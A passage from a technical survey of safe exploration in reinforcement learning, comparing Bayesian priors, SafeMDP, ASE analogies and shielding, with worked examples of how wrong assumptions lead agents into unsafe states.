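A successor to Cautious RL makes the agent's uncertainty about transitions part of the calculation. Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, attach to every pair a list of numbers α, one for each possible next state. The designer chooses the starting values, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching number. The estimated probability of a next state is its α divided by the total. The starting values therefore work like observations made before learning began, and people call them pseudo-counts. (Mathematically, they define a Dirichlet distribution over the transition probabilities.)

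The agent estimates the risk of each action over the next few steps, this time assuming that it will follow up with the safest actions it knows. It then adds a margin for uncertainty:

upper limit = estimated risk + √( variance · C / (1 − C) )

C is the required confidence, which falls as the agent revisits the state. With an estimated risk of 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.05 and C at 0.9, the upper limit on the risk is 0.2. The agent chooses among actions whose upper limit is below the designer's maximum. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk.

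Mitta and colleagues tried three priors on a bridge where the intended move succeeds 96 per cent of the time and each of the four alternatives has a probability of 1 per cent. The results are averages over ten agents:

| Starting α: intended move / each alternative | Maximum risk | Unsafe entries | Crossings | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 1% | 417.9 | 506.0 | 1,500 |
| 1 / 1 | 33% | 54.2 | 404.3 | 500 |
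| 12 / 1 | 1% | 0.5 | 384.6 | 500 |
| 96 / 1 | 1% | 14.4 | 407.4 | 500 |
| 96 / 1 | 0.33% | 1.1 | 421.3 | 500 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | none | 990.5 | 414.6 | 1,500 |

At a maximum risk of 1 per cent, the agent had far more accidents with the accurate prior (96 / 1) than with the overly pessimistic one (12 / 1). The accurate prior correctly gave a 1 per cent chance of slipping sideways into danger, which was just within the limit, so the agent walked along the edge. The pessimistic prior gave a 6.25 per cent chance, so the agent stayed one square further away.

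Too much pessimism was also dangerous. With the 1 / 1 prior and a 1 per cent limit, every action near an unsafe square looked equally risky and over the limit, so the agent, which had to do something, picked one at random. If that action did no harm, it became the safest one known and the agent repeated it every time. In one run the action was to stay put beside the drop, and the agent did so until it slipped off.

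The advantage of moderate pessimism also depended on the task. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, the 12 / 1 prior at the 1 per cent limit gave 14.5 unsafe entries and only 17.6 crossings, while the accurate prior gave 15.4 unsafe entries and 391.7 crossings.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) presents the most recent planner in this line of work. The planner keeps the same kind of counts and searches ahead in models sampled from its belief. In one version, a guard checks whether the chosen action is too likely to lead directly to an unsafe state, and if so the agent takes its second choice instead. Over 40 training episodes on a 10-by-10 grid, the guard reduced violations from 21.51 to 18.67, or about 13 per cent. In the first ten episodes it made almost no difference, with 8.23 violations against 8.14.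 The guard relies on a learned model, so it can detect few dangers before the agent has encountered them.

### When the prior puts a 20 per cent danger at 1 per cent

Suppose an untried action leads to a fatal slip with probability 0.2, but the designer's prior puts this at 0.01, and the risk threshold is 0.1. If the prior is worth W pseudo-counts, then after n trials with k slips the estimate is

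(0.01 · W + k) / (W + n)

With slips at their average rate, k is 0.2n, and the estimate reaches 0.1 after 0.9 · W trials.

| Weight of the prior, W | Trials until the estimate reaches 10% | Slips by then | Chance of no slip in that many trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 2 | 13% |
| 100 | 90 | 18 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | practically zero |

Raising the estimate to 19 per cent, close to the true value, takes 18 · W trials, or 1,800 when W is 100. If someone can reset the agent after each slip, the slips are only setbacks. But if a slip destroys the agent, it lasts five trials on average and has a 96 per cent chance of being destroyed within 14. Its own data never correct the prior, because it survives only the trials in which it doesn't slip, and four such trials lower the estimate from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent.

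A margin for uncertainty helps only if the prior expresses uncertainty. With W at 100 and C at 0.9, Mitta and colleagues' formula puts the upper limit at 4 per cent, so the agent may take the action. Raising C to 0.99 lifts the limit to 10.9 per cent, which would block the action, but also raising W to 1,000 brings the limit back down to 4.1 per cent.

Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee fails in the same way, because δ is a probability under the agent's belief. Suppose the fatal slip can happen only on the way home and the rest of the trip is certain. With W at 100, the penalty for doubt is about 0.007, so the estimated probability of return is 0.983. This exceeds a safety level of 0.98, so the agent sets out, but it actually gets home only 80 per cent of the time.

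Cautious RL discards the designer's model after one visit, so it would correct the error much faster. If the first trial is harmless, a slip on any of the next eight brings the estimated probability of slipping to at least 10 per cent. This faster correction helps an agent that can survive the slip.

Wrong priors also reduce reward. *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) found in its experiments that the method that earned the most reward with a reasonable prior earned the least with a misleading one.

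A prior meant to express no knowledge can still be dangerously optimistic. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) notes that a common default is a pseudo-count of 1 for every state in the table. In a table of 400 states with one trap, this gives an untried action a 0.25 per cent chance of leading to the trap, and the prior counts as much as 400 observations. If the true chance is 20 per cent, the estimate needs about 390 trials to reach 10 per cent. Mitta and colleagues' 1 / 1 prior avoids this problem because it counts only the squares that a single move can reach.

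## Growing a safe set by assuming nearby states are alike

An agent that relies on pseudo-counts learns about an action only by taking it. But if neighbouring states are usually about equally safe, a measurement in one state also gives the agent information about states it has not visited. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) introduces SafeMDP, a method based on this assumption. SafeMDP treats every state outside the safe seed as unsafe until nearby measurements show that it is safe.

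In SafeMDP, each action has a fixed outcome that the agent knows from the start. The agent does not know the safety value r(s) of each state, which must not fall below a threshold h, but it gets a noisy measurement of that value when it visits the state. All uncertainty about the environment must therefore be modelled as uncertainty about the safety values. In the Mars experiment, for instance, the rover can drive between any two adjacent squares in the model as if the ground were flat, and a slope too steep to climb is represented as a move with a low safety value.

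### What one measurement certifies

The designer supplies a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast safety can change with distance:

difference between r(s) and r(s′) ≤ L · d(s, s′)

where d is the distance between the two states. Suppose safety must be at least 0, the agent measures exactly 0.5 where it stands, and L is 0.4 per step. The neighbouring state then has a value of at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the agent can certify it without having been there. Two steps away the guaranteed minimum is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. That state may be perfectly safe, with a value as high as 1.3, but for now the agent must treat it as unsafe. Once it has moved to the neighbour, it can measure again. A value of 0.6 there would certify the next state, and a value of 0.3 would not.

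Real measurements are noisy, so the agent needs a way to pool them. SafeMDP uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every state a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ. The designer chooses its kernel, a formula for how closely the values of two states go together at a given distance. Take a common kernel, and suppose that before any data arrive each state has an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single exact measurement y then gives, for a state at distance d,

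k = exp(−d² / (2ℓ²))

μ = k · y

σ = √(1 − k²)

The length scale ℓ sets how far a measurement's influence reaches. If ℓ is 2 steps, the standard deviation is 0 at the measured state, 0.47 one step away and 0.80 two steps away. Four steps away it is 0.99, so the agent knows almost as little about that state as before the measurement.

The agent uses μ and σ to compute a confidence interval, μ ± √β · σ, where a larger β means more caution. For each state, it keeps only the overlap of all the intervals computed so far, whose ends are the lower bound l(s) and the upper bound u(s). The lower bound therefore never falls, so the safe set never shrinks. This is harmless while every interval contains the true value, but if one does not, the agent may wrongly certify a state as safe, and later measurements cannot reverse the error.

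### Certified, reachable and returnable

In each round, a new state must pass three tests to join the safe set:

- Certified: some state s′ in the safe set has l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.
- Reachable: a single action leads to the new state from the safe set.
- Returnable: the agent can get from the new state back to the safe set through certified states alone.

For the third test, the agent starts with the existing safe set and adds every certified state that has an action leading into that set. It repeats this with the enlarged set until nothing changes, so a state can pass even if the way back takes many steps. A ledge below the agent may pass the first two tests but fail the third if every way off it runs through uncertified states. Because the agent knows all the transitions, the test is a simple search, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's rover had to solve a large optimisation problem at every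 step to plan its way home.

When safety depends on the action as well as the state, Turchetta and colleagues add a state for each action, which the agent passes through on its way to the next state. The method then runs unchanged, and it can certify driving down a slope as safe without certifying the drive back up.

Next, the agent decides where to measure. Measuring a state s can grow the safe set only if a good result would certify a new state, which requires u(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h for some uncertified state s′. States that meet this condition are called expanders. With L at 0.4, a state with an interval from 0.3 to 0.6 is an expander, because a result of 0.6 would certify its neighbour, but a state with an interval from 0.1 to 0.35 is not. The agent picks the expander with the widest interval, takes the shortest path to it through certified states, and measures there. It stops when no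 expander has an interval wider than a chosen accuracy ε. Optimism thus affects only where inside the safe set the agent measures, whereas Huh and Yang's agent has to cross the border to learn about the states beyond it.

### What "complete" exploration leaves out

The theorem behind SafeMDP requires that the seed is safe and that the agent can travel between any two of its states without leaving it. (A single state where the agent can stay put will do.) L must be correct and the noise bounded. The designer must also know an upper bound B on how rough the safety function is. The theorem measures roughness by a norm, a single number that grows as the function varies more sharply than the kernel suggests. (The full name is the norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the family of functions that belongs to the kernel.) Finally, β has to grow with the number of measurements t:

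β = 2B + 300 · γ · log³(t/δ)

where γ is the most information that t measurements could give about the function. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state, however long it runs. With the same probability, after a finite number of measurements the safe set contains every state that an agent starting from the seed could certify with measurements accurate to ε. Halving ε makes the bound on that number at least four times as large.

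This falls short of finding every safe state. Suppose the safety values along a corridor are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the seed is the first square. All five squares are safe, and an L of 0.4 is correct. The agent certifies the second square and measures 0.3 there. It can go no further, because it needs a value of at least h + L where it stands to certify the next square, and 0.3 − 0.4 is negative. The last three squares therefore stay off limits, as would a safe plateau on the far side of a canyon. If a cautious designer sets L to 0.8, the agent never leaves the first square, yet its exploration still counts as complete under the theorem's definition.

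### A rover beside a crater

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on real terrain data from a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. One corner held a hill too steep to climb and another a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the safety threshold at 25 degrees, which allows a rise of up to 0.47 metres from one square to the next. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe action.

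| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | No unsafe action; explored over 80% of the safely reachable area |
| Without expanders | No unsafe action; explored only a small part of that area |
| Without the return test | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| Without the safety test | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

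The comparison covers a single map and tested a different version of the algorithm from the one in the theorem. The tested version certified states directly from the Gaussian process and used the Lipschitz constant only to pick expanders. It also fixed β at 2, which by the paper's formula gives intervals of 1.41 standard deviations on either side. The theorem's formula gives about 488 standard deviations after 525 measurements, with δ at 0.05 and γ at only 1. An agent with intervals that wide would hardly certify anything. Turchetta and colleagues say their choice of β aims at safety in each iteration, not over the whole run.

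They also tuned the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. A rover cannot do this on ground it has yet to cross. The tuning matters because in this version only the kernel makes unmeasured ground count as unsafe. They set the length scale to 14.5 metres and the initial standard deviation of the heights to 10 metres. With these values, the model allows for a climb of about 1.3 metres on an unmeasured step, far above the limit of 0.47 metres. With a length scale of 40 metres instead, the same formulas would allow for a climb of only 0.46 metres. The rover would then have started out optimistic, certifying every step on the map, including those in the crater, before taking its first measurement.

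### When safety changes faster than the designer assumed

The agent that measures 0.5 and assumes an L of 0.4 can enter an unsafe state if the true constant is 0.8. The neighbour's value could then be as low as −0.3, but the agent calculates a minimum of 0.1 and certifies the neighbour as safe. This can happen even without measurement noise, so measuring the first state more carefully would not prevent it. Any measured value from 0.4 up to 0.8 can lead to the same mistake. If the agent survives, it finds that safety has changed by 0.8 in one step, which contradicts the assumed constant, but SafeMDP has no rule for revising the constant.

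A length scale that is too long causes the same problem in a Gaussian process. In the earlier example, with ℓ at 2 and β at 2, a measurement of 0.5 gives a lower bound of −0.22 one step away, so the neighbour is not certified as safe. If the designer sets ℓ to 8, the same measurement gives lower bounds of 0.32 one step away and 0.14 two steps away, so both states are certified.

The best evidence on how often such errors cause harm comes from tests of SafeOpt, the method that SafeMDP extends. SafeOpt does safe Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of a machine in few trials while avoiding settings that perform below a threshold. It has no transitions between states, so it can try any setting it has certified. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) ran each version of SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 artificial functions with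 a norm of 10, with 20 trials per run. All versions received a valid Lipschitz constant, so they differed only in how they used the Gaussian process. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, a fix discussed below.

| Version | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Runs that never got started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals fixed at 2 standard deviations | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% |
| Norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% |
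| Norm assumed to be 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% |
| Norm assumed to be 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.34% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% |

The fixed interval in the first row is a common shortcut. Fiedler and colleagues list SafeMDP among the methods that use it, although the square root in SafeMDP's formula makes its intervals even narrower.

With the norm set at a quarter of its true value, the average violation rate was 0.86 per cent, below the 1 per cent the designer had allowed. But the guarantee has to hold for every function, and on the worst one more than an eighth of runs were unsafe. More cautious settings kept many runs from ever starting, almost a third with the correct norm and more than two thirds with double that.

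The violation rates depend on the test functions. The safety threshold was just below each function's average value, so unsafe settings were common. In a further test with a length scale four times too long, the paper reports violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs but only 9.43 per cent (943 in 10,000) on the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the overall rate cannot be higher than the rate on the worst function.

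### Repairs and the assumptions they need

Fiedler and colleagues argue that designers currently have no way to derive a bound on the norm from what engineers usually know about a machine. LoSBO therefore does without one. It certifies a setting x if, for some measurement y at a setting x′ it has already tried,

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. With y at 0.5 and L at 0.4, the neighbour passes as long as E is at most 0.1. The Gaussian process now serves only to choose the next trial, so an error in it can waste time but cannot cause a violation. If L and E are correct, the guarantee is absolute, with no δ. There is no proof, however, that LoSBO explores everything it could. Its perfect record was also a foregone conclusion, because the researchers computed L from the test functions themselves and added 10 per cent.

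Outside such tests, someone has to supply L. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, say that both L and the noise bound are usually unknown. Estimating L from data doesn't solve the problem, because the trials needed for the estimate must be safe before L is known.

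PACSBO estimates the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further. Its method generates random functions that fit the measurements to within the noise, computes the norm of each, and uses one of the highest norms as the bound. By the paper's theorem, 64 random functions are enough for the bound to hold with 90 per cent probability, at 99 per cent confidence. A neural network can raise the bound further, but the theorem does not depend on it. The method also ran on a real inverted pendulum.

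The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, which seems no easier to check than the original bound. The designer chooses the range of the random functions' coefficients, and a narrow range produces gentle functions and a low bound. Measurements taken only on gentle ground fit gentle functions well, whether or not there is a cliff further on.

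### Hazards that change with time

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (Wachi, Kajino and Munawar, 2018) adapted SafeMDP to hazards that change over time, such as the moving shadows near the Moon's poles, which can leave a solar-powered rover without sunlight. It added a second Lipschitz constant to limit how quickly safety can change over time. The paper excludes hazards with sharp edges, such as cliffs and rocks, and hazards that appear between one step and the next.

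When safety changes over time, a state's safety certificate can expire. Suppose a state has a guaranteed minimum safety of 0.1, and safety can change by up to 0.05 per time step. Without new measurements, the state loses its certificate after the second step. The safe set can therefore shrink, and a route back to an earlier state doesn't help if that state is no longer certified safe. The return test instead requires an action that leads to a state that will still be safe at the next step.

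In 100 randomly generated grids, the method had no failures, while an agent that treated safety as constant failed in 36. However, the method was cautious and recognised only 43 per cent of the safe states. In a simulation based on images of the lunar south pole, it took no unsafe actions and recognised 24 per cent of the safe states, while the agent that treated safety as constant took 17 unsafe actions. Both tests suited the method, because Wachi and colleagues built the limit on change into the grids and interpolated between five images to simulate the sunlight, which made it change gradually.

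### An optimistic set beside the pessimistic one

SafeMDP maps safety without regard to reward, so it may spend most of its time certifying states the agent has no reason to visit. Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, deal with this by keeping two safe sets. The pessimistic set contains the states that pass SafeMDP's three tests. The optimistic set uses upper bounds instead of lower ones, so it contains every state that could still turn out to be safe. States outside the optimistic set are almost certainly unsafe, and states in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one are undecided. The agent enters only states in the pessimistic set.

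The optimistic set lets the agent work out when it can stop exploring. The agent plans as if every undecided state were safe and gave the highest reward the data allow, while every certified state gave the lowest. If this plan never leaves the pessimistic set, certifying more states cannot increase the agent's reward. Suppose the agent can stay in a certified state that gives at least 0.8 per step. It stops exploring and turns to collecting reward if no undecided state could give more than 0.7, but carries on exploring if a nearby undecided state might give 0.9 per step indefinitely.

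Wachi and Sui prove that the agent stays safe with high probability and that, after a limited number of steps, it earns nearly as much as the best policy within the region it could certify from its seed. A more practical variant weights each undecided state by its probability of being safe. This variant performs better in experiments but lacks the guarantee about reward. Neither stopping rule affects safety, because both determine only how long the agent keeps expanding the pessimistic set.

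The proofs use the same kind of smoothness assumptions as SafeMDP, and the experiments again fix β at 2. In the grid experiment, the agent could also observe neighbouring states before entering them, as Moldovan and Abbeel's agent could. It therefore relied much less on the smoothness assumption than an agent that can measure only the state it occupies.

### ActSafe: safe policies in place of safe states

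In *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the agent knows the cost of every state and action but has to learn the transitions. The states are continuous, so the agent cannot list them, and the safe set therefore contains policies instead. A policy is safe if its expected total cost per episode stays within a budget.

From the data so far, the agent derives a set of plausible models of the transitions. The pessimistic cost of a policy is its highest expected cost under any of them. A new policy joins the safe set if it is close enough to a policy π that is already in it:

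pessimistic cost of π + most that the change of policy could add ≤ budget

The second term serves the same purpose as L · d in SafeMDP, and it depends on Lipschitz constants for both the costs and the transitions. From the safe set, the agent runs the policy it expects to visit the states and actions where its model is least certain. This narrows the range of plausible models, which lowers the pessimistic cost estimates and adds more policies to the safe set. After a set number of episodes, the agent switches to pursuing reward.

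If the smoothness assumptions hold, then with high probability every episode stays within the budget, and the agent eventually earns nearly the best reward in the part of the policy space it can reach. The theorem's bound on the number of exploration episodes grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by 64 or more. The practical version drops the comparison between neighbouring policies and checks only the pessimistic cost of each candidate.

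This version used a Gaussian process as its model and learned to control a simulated pendulum and a pole on a cart over ten episodes each without incurring any cost. A variant that planned with the average model incurred costs but earned more reward afterwards.

For tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, ActSafe uses several neural networks as its set of plausible models. As and colleagues consider it impractical to keep an agent safe when its networks start with random weights and it has no other prior knowledge, so they gave every method a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which violations carried no penalty. After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the budget far less than the three methods they compared it with. The warm-up takes the place of the safe seed, and somebody has to make it harmless, for example by supervising the agent or running it in a simulator.

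## Proving safety by analogy with actions already tried

SafeMDP carries safety values over from one state to its neighbours, but the agent needs to know in advance where every action leads. In Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), by Roderick and colleagues, the designer instead marks immediately dangerous state-action pairs with a negative reward, and the agent has to learn where actions lead. Because outcomes are random, it learns the transition probabilities of pairs in its safe seed by trying them, then applies the results to similar pairs outside the seed. Similarly, a tightrope walker might practise on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers.

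### Borrowing data from another pair

For any two pairs, the designer supplies an analogy, which has two parts. The first is a matching α between their next states. On the ropes, a position on the real rope corresponds to the same position on the practice rope. The second is a number Δ that limits how far the transition probabilities can differ:

sum over s′ of | P(s′ | s, a) − P(α(s′) | z, b) | ≤ Δ

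Here (s, a) is the untried pair and (z, b) is the tried one. The sum is 0 if the pairs behave identically and 2 if they have no outcomes in common. Δ is 0 for the two ropes, assuming that wind and nerves make no difference.

After n trials of a pair, the agent has a set of observed frequencies. With high probability, their total distance from the true transition probabilities is at most

w = √( 2 · [ ln(2^S − 2) − ln δ_T ] / n )

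where S is the number of states and δ_T is the accepted chance that this limit is wrong. An untried pair has no limit of its own. But the frequencies for (z, b), relabelled with α, can differ from the true probabilities for (s, a) by at most w + Δ, since at worst the two errors add up. For each pair, ASE uses whichever source gives the smallest total, either the pair's own data or those of an analogue.

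The published pseudocode uses this sum to choose the analogue but then records only w as the width of the interval. If implemented as written, a thoroughly tested pair could count as evidence about a pair that the designer had declared unrelated. This is presumably a mistake, so the calculations below use the full sum.

### From similar probabilities to a certificate

The designer must also supply τ, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the environment. If τ is 0.2, every next state that can occur has a probability of at least 0.2. ASE considers an untried pair a candidate for the safe set if its reward is not negative and its interval is narrower than τ/2. An interval that narrow rules out any outcome that the analogue never produced, so the agent knows every possible next state without having tried the action.

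A candidate must then be reachable and returnable, as in SafeMDP, though only one of its possible outcomes has to lead back towards the safe set. ASE adds a closure test, which requires every possible outcome to leave the agent with an action that is in the safe set or still a candidate.

Rejecting one candidate can make others fail, so ASE repeats the tests until nothing changes. SafeMDP does not need the closure test because each of its actions has a single outcome. Suppose a jump lands on the next island 80 per cent of the time and on a bare rock otherwise. A route home from the island satisfies the return test, but the closure test also requires the rock to have a safe action that remains in the set. If the surviving pairs pass all the tests, the agent can return with probability 1, because it stays in a finite region where it has some chance of getting home from every state.

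The agent can add a whole island to its safe set before visiting it, provided that the necessary moves, including the jump back, are sufficiently analogous to moves it has already tried on its starting island.

### Practising what the plan needs

ASE could test every safe pair until it had certified everything it could. To save time, it practises only for the route it hopes to take:

1. The agent plans a route to the goal, using the most favourable transition probabilities that the intervals allow.
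2. It lists every pair that the plan might use. If they are all in the safe set, it follows the plan.
3. Otherwise, it looks at the pairs where the plan leaves the safe set. If the interval for such a pair is too wide, the agent practises on safe pairs whose Δ to it is below τ/4. If the interval is narrow enough, the agent looks at the pairs beyond it, which may form the missing way back.
4. After a trial, it updates the intervals, the safe set and the plan.
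5. If no safe pair can provide the missing evidence, it marks the pairs at the border as unsafe and plans another route.

The limit of τ/4 leaves the other half of the permitted width for sampling error, which the agent can reduce by collecting more samples. As with Wachi and Sui's two safe sets, the agent is optimistic about unvisited pairs when it plans and pessimistic when it decides whether to visit them.

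### What the theorem requires

Roderick and colleagues prove that ASE meets their Safe-PAC-MDP criterion. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never takes an unsafe action, and the number of steps at which it falls more than ε short of the best safe policy is at most of order

H · m · S · A · 1 / (ε · (1 − γ)) · ln(1/δ)

with m, the number of trials ASE records for each pair, roughly proportional to S/ε² + ln(S · A/ε)/ε². A is the number of actions, and H measures how long the agent needs to travel between states. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by about eight. These are steps that earn too little reward, and none of them is a crash.

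Like SafeMDP, ASE needs a seed that is safe and connected. The larger region of state-action pairs with a guaranteed way back must also be connected, with a limit on travel times. "Best safe policy" means the best within that region, which excludes any harmless area the agent cannot leave, even if that area holds most of the reward. ASE also needs enough analogies, because it leaves out any part of the region that it cannot certify from pairs it already has.

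The analogies and τ must both be correct. Suppose the analogy is accurate, Δ is 0.04 and the tried action never leads to a fall. The untried action could still lead to one with probability 0.02, because moving 0.02 from one outcome to another changes both probabilities by 0.02, a total of 0.04. ASE rules this out only because 0.02 is below the stated τ of 0.2. If τ is wrong and the probability of a fall is 0.02, an agent that takes that action 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of falling at least once.

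### Islands and platforms

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in two simulated environments with random transitions. In the first, the agent had to jump between five islands of grid squares surrounded by dangerous ones. Two state-action pairs counted as analogous if they had the same action and nearby states. The second was a platform game with surfaces of sand, ice and concrete, in which a bad jump could make a fall unavoidable several steps before it happened. Analogous pairs there had the same action and surface type and differed only in horizontal position.

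The comparison included three standard methods with no safety test. Model-Based Interval Estimation (MBIE) plans optimistically within its intervals, as ASE does, while R-Max explores exhaustively and ε-greedy sometimes acts at random. All three received the same analogies because exploring without them would have taken too long.

| Method | Average unsafe states entered: islands | Average unsafe states entered: platforms |
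|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| ε-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| R-Max | 5,016 | 542 |
| ASE and the other safe methods | 0 | 0 |

The other safe methods were versions of R-Max and ε-greedy confined to the certified set, and a version of ASE that expanded the set in every direction. Roderick and colleagues measured efficiency by counting the actions that were worse than the best safe one by more than 0.01, not the steps to the goal. ASE took far fewer such actions than the other safe methods. On the platforms, it practised only on the right-hand side of its seed, where it could learn what it needed to reach the goal, whereas the safe R-Max explored much more widely.

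MBIE's relatively low counts show that exploring only towards the goal already prevents many accidents. The safe methods' zero counts are good evidence that the certificate works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often a designer's analogies would hold outside a game, where nobody can read the surface type from the program.

### A tile that turns out to be icy

For example, suppose an agent moves on a grid of 25 tiles, with τ at 0.2 and δ_T at 0.001. On tile A, moving right works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Moving right on tile B should lead to tile C, but the agent has never tried it. Both B and C are in the safe seed, but there is a drop just beyond C. The designer declares moving right on B analogous to moving right on A, with Δ at 0.04.

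The certificate requires a total width below 0.1, so A's own width has to fall below 0.06. That takes 13,465 trials:

| Trials on A | Width for A | Width for B, including Δ | First move right on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.110 | Forbidden |
| 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.089 | Certified |
| 100,000 | 0.022 | 0.062 | Certified |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.047 | Certified |

After 20,000 trials, the agent concludes that moving right on B can only lead to C or leave it on B. Both states are in the seed, so the move passes all the tests and the agent may take it for the first time. The agent needs far more trials if rare outcomes are possible. With τ at 0.01 and Δ reduced in proportion, the same certificate takes about 5.4 million.

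If B is icy, moving right carries the agent to C half the time and past C over the edge the other half. The true difference from A is then 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1, which is 25 times the stated Δ. Trials on A cannot reveal this, because A isn't icy. They only narrow B's interval around the wrong probabilities, and the agent's first move right on B has a 50 per cent chance of going over the edge.

If someone resets the agent after each fall, the data from A also delay the correction. ASE keeps using A's data until B's own interval is narrower. This takes about 6,100 moves on B, with about 3,000 falls, after 20,000 trials on A, and about 22,000 moves, with 11,000 falls, after a million trials on A. (Both estimates assume that ASE keeps recording trials that long.) Even then the move stays certified, because ASE never removes a pair from the safe set. A single slide past C would prove that one of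 the assumptions was false, but the algorithm doesn't check for contradictions.

A false analogy can also make the agent too cautious. If the agent practises on an icy tile in the middle of the seed and B is actually dry, it will expect to slide off B. It will therefore avoid the move, losing a route but coming to no harm.

### Checking the analogy first

To discover the ice in time, the agent needs evidence about B that it can gather safely. A sensor that recognises ice could provide this evidence, as the surface types do in the platform game, but the agent would then need an icy tile in the seed to practise on. It could also move left on B, away from the drop, and see whether it slides. That test assumes the ice affects both directions equally, which is another analogy, though probably a safer one.

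*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats two states as equivalent if the same sequences of actions have the same expected outcomes in both, but only for the sequences included in the comparison. Two states could therefore match on every sequence compared and still differ on an omitted move towards a drop. Success with the same policy is even weaker evidence that two states are alike. *SRSA* (2025), on transferring skills between robotic assembly tasks, warns that one policy can succeed equally often on two tasks whose dynamics differ.

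Software can also look for broken analogies in the agent's own data. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) do this for symmetries, such as the assumption that a task works the same way after a quarter turn. An obstacle on one side breaks the symmetry there. They train one predictor that must obey the symmetry and one that need not, and stop relying on the symmetry wherever the two disagree unusually strongly. This limits the damage from a local exception, which could otherwise distort value estimates throughout the table. Their bound multiplies the largest one-step error by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. However, both predictors learn from observed transitions, so neither has direct evidence about a move the agent has never made. The method would probably detect the ice on B after some slides, which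 is too late if the first one is fatal.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, infer hidden properties such as friction or gravity from transitions as the agent runs. Their shield uses these estimates to predict danger and blocks risky actions, with a margin for prediction errors. Moves on A would reveal ice covering the whole floor before the agent reached B, but they would not reveal ice on B alone. Their theorem also concerns the average rate of cost, a weaker guarantee than never taking a dangerous action.

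Estimating Δ from data, much as Tokmak and colleagues estimate smoothness, would have the same problem, because the data would come from tiles the agent had already tried. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the designer start from any prior model with a known bound on how far the true dynamics differ from it. That bound plays the same role as Δ, and a false bound would be just as dangerous.

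Asking a person avoids some of these problems, but the agent has to know when to ask. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the agent asks its mentor when the current state is far from anything it has experienced, according to a given measure of distance. If that measure accounts for a tile's position but not its surface, B looks familiar, and the agent moves right without asking.

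## Shields built from a given model or from recorded runs

ASE has to learn from experience where state-action pairs lead, because its designer specifies only how they resemble each other. The agent doesn't need this experience if the designer can supply a model that lists the possible outcomes of every action. A computer then uses the model to work out before training which actions could end in an unsafe state, and a shield blocks them. The shield covers states the agent has never visited, provided that the model includes them. The assumption about unvisited pairs is therefore part of the model instead of the table of safety estimates.

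*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shielding to reinforcement learning. The designer supplies a safety rule and an abstraction, which is a simplified model of what can follow each action. The rule may cover sequences of events as well as single states. The abstraction does not have to include probabilities and can leave out anything that does not affect safety.

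### A game solved before training

The computer treats the rule and the abstraction as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent picks the outcomes from those the abstraction allows. Working backwards, the computer marks every state in which the opponent can force a violation at the next step. It then marks the states from which the opponent can force the agent into a marked state, and repeats this until there are no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, where the agent can stay safe forever whatever the opponent does. The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in that region. The flags in Castellano and colleagues' barrier function spread backwards in much the same way, but the agent has to suffer damage before any flag is set.

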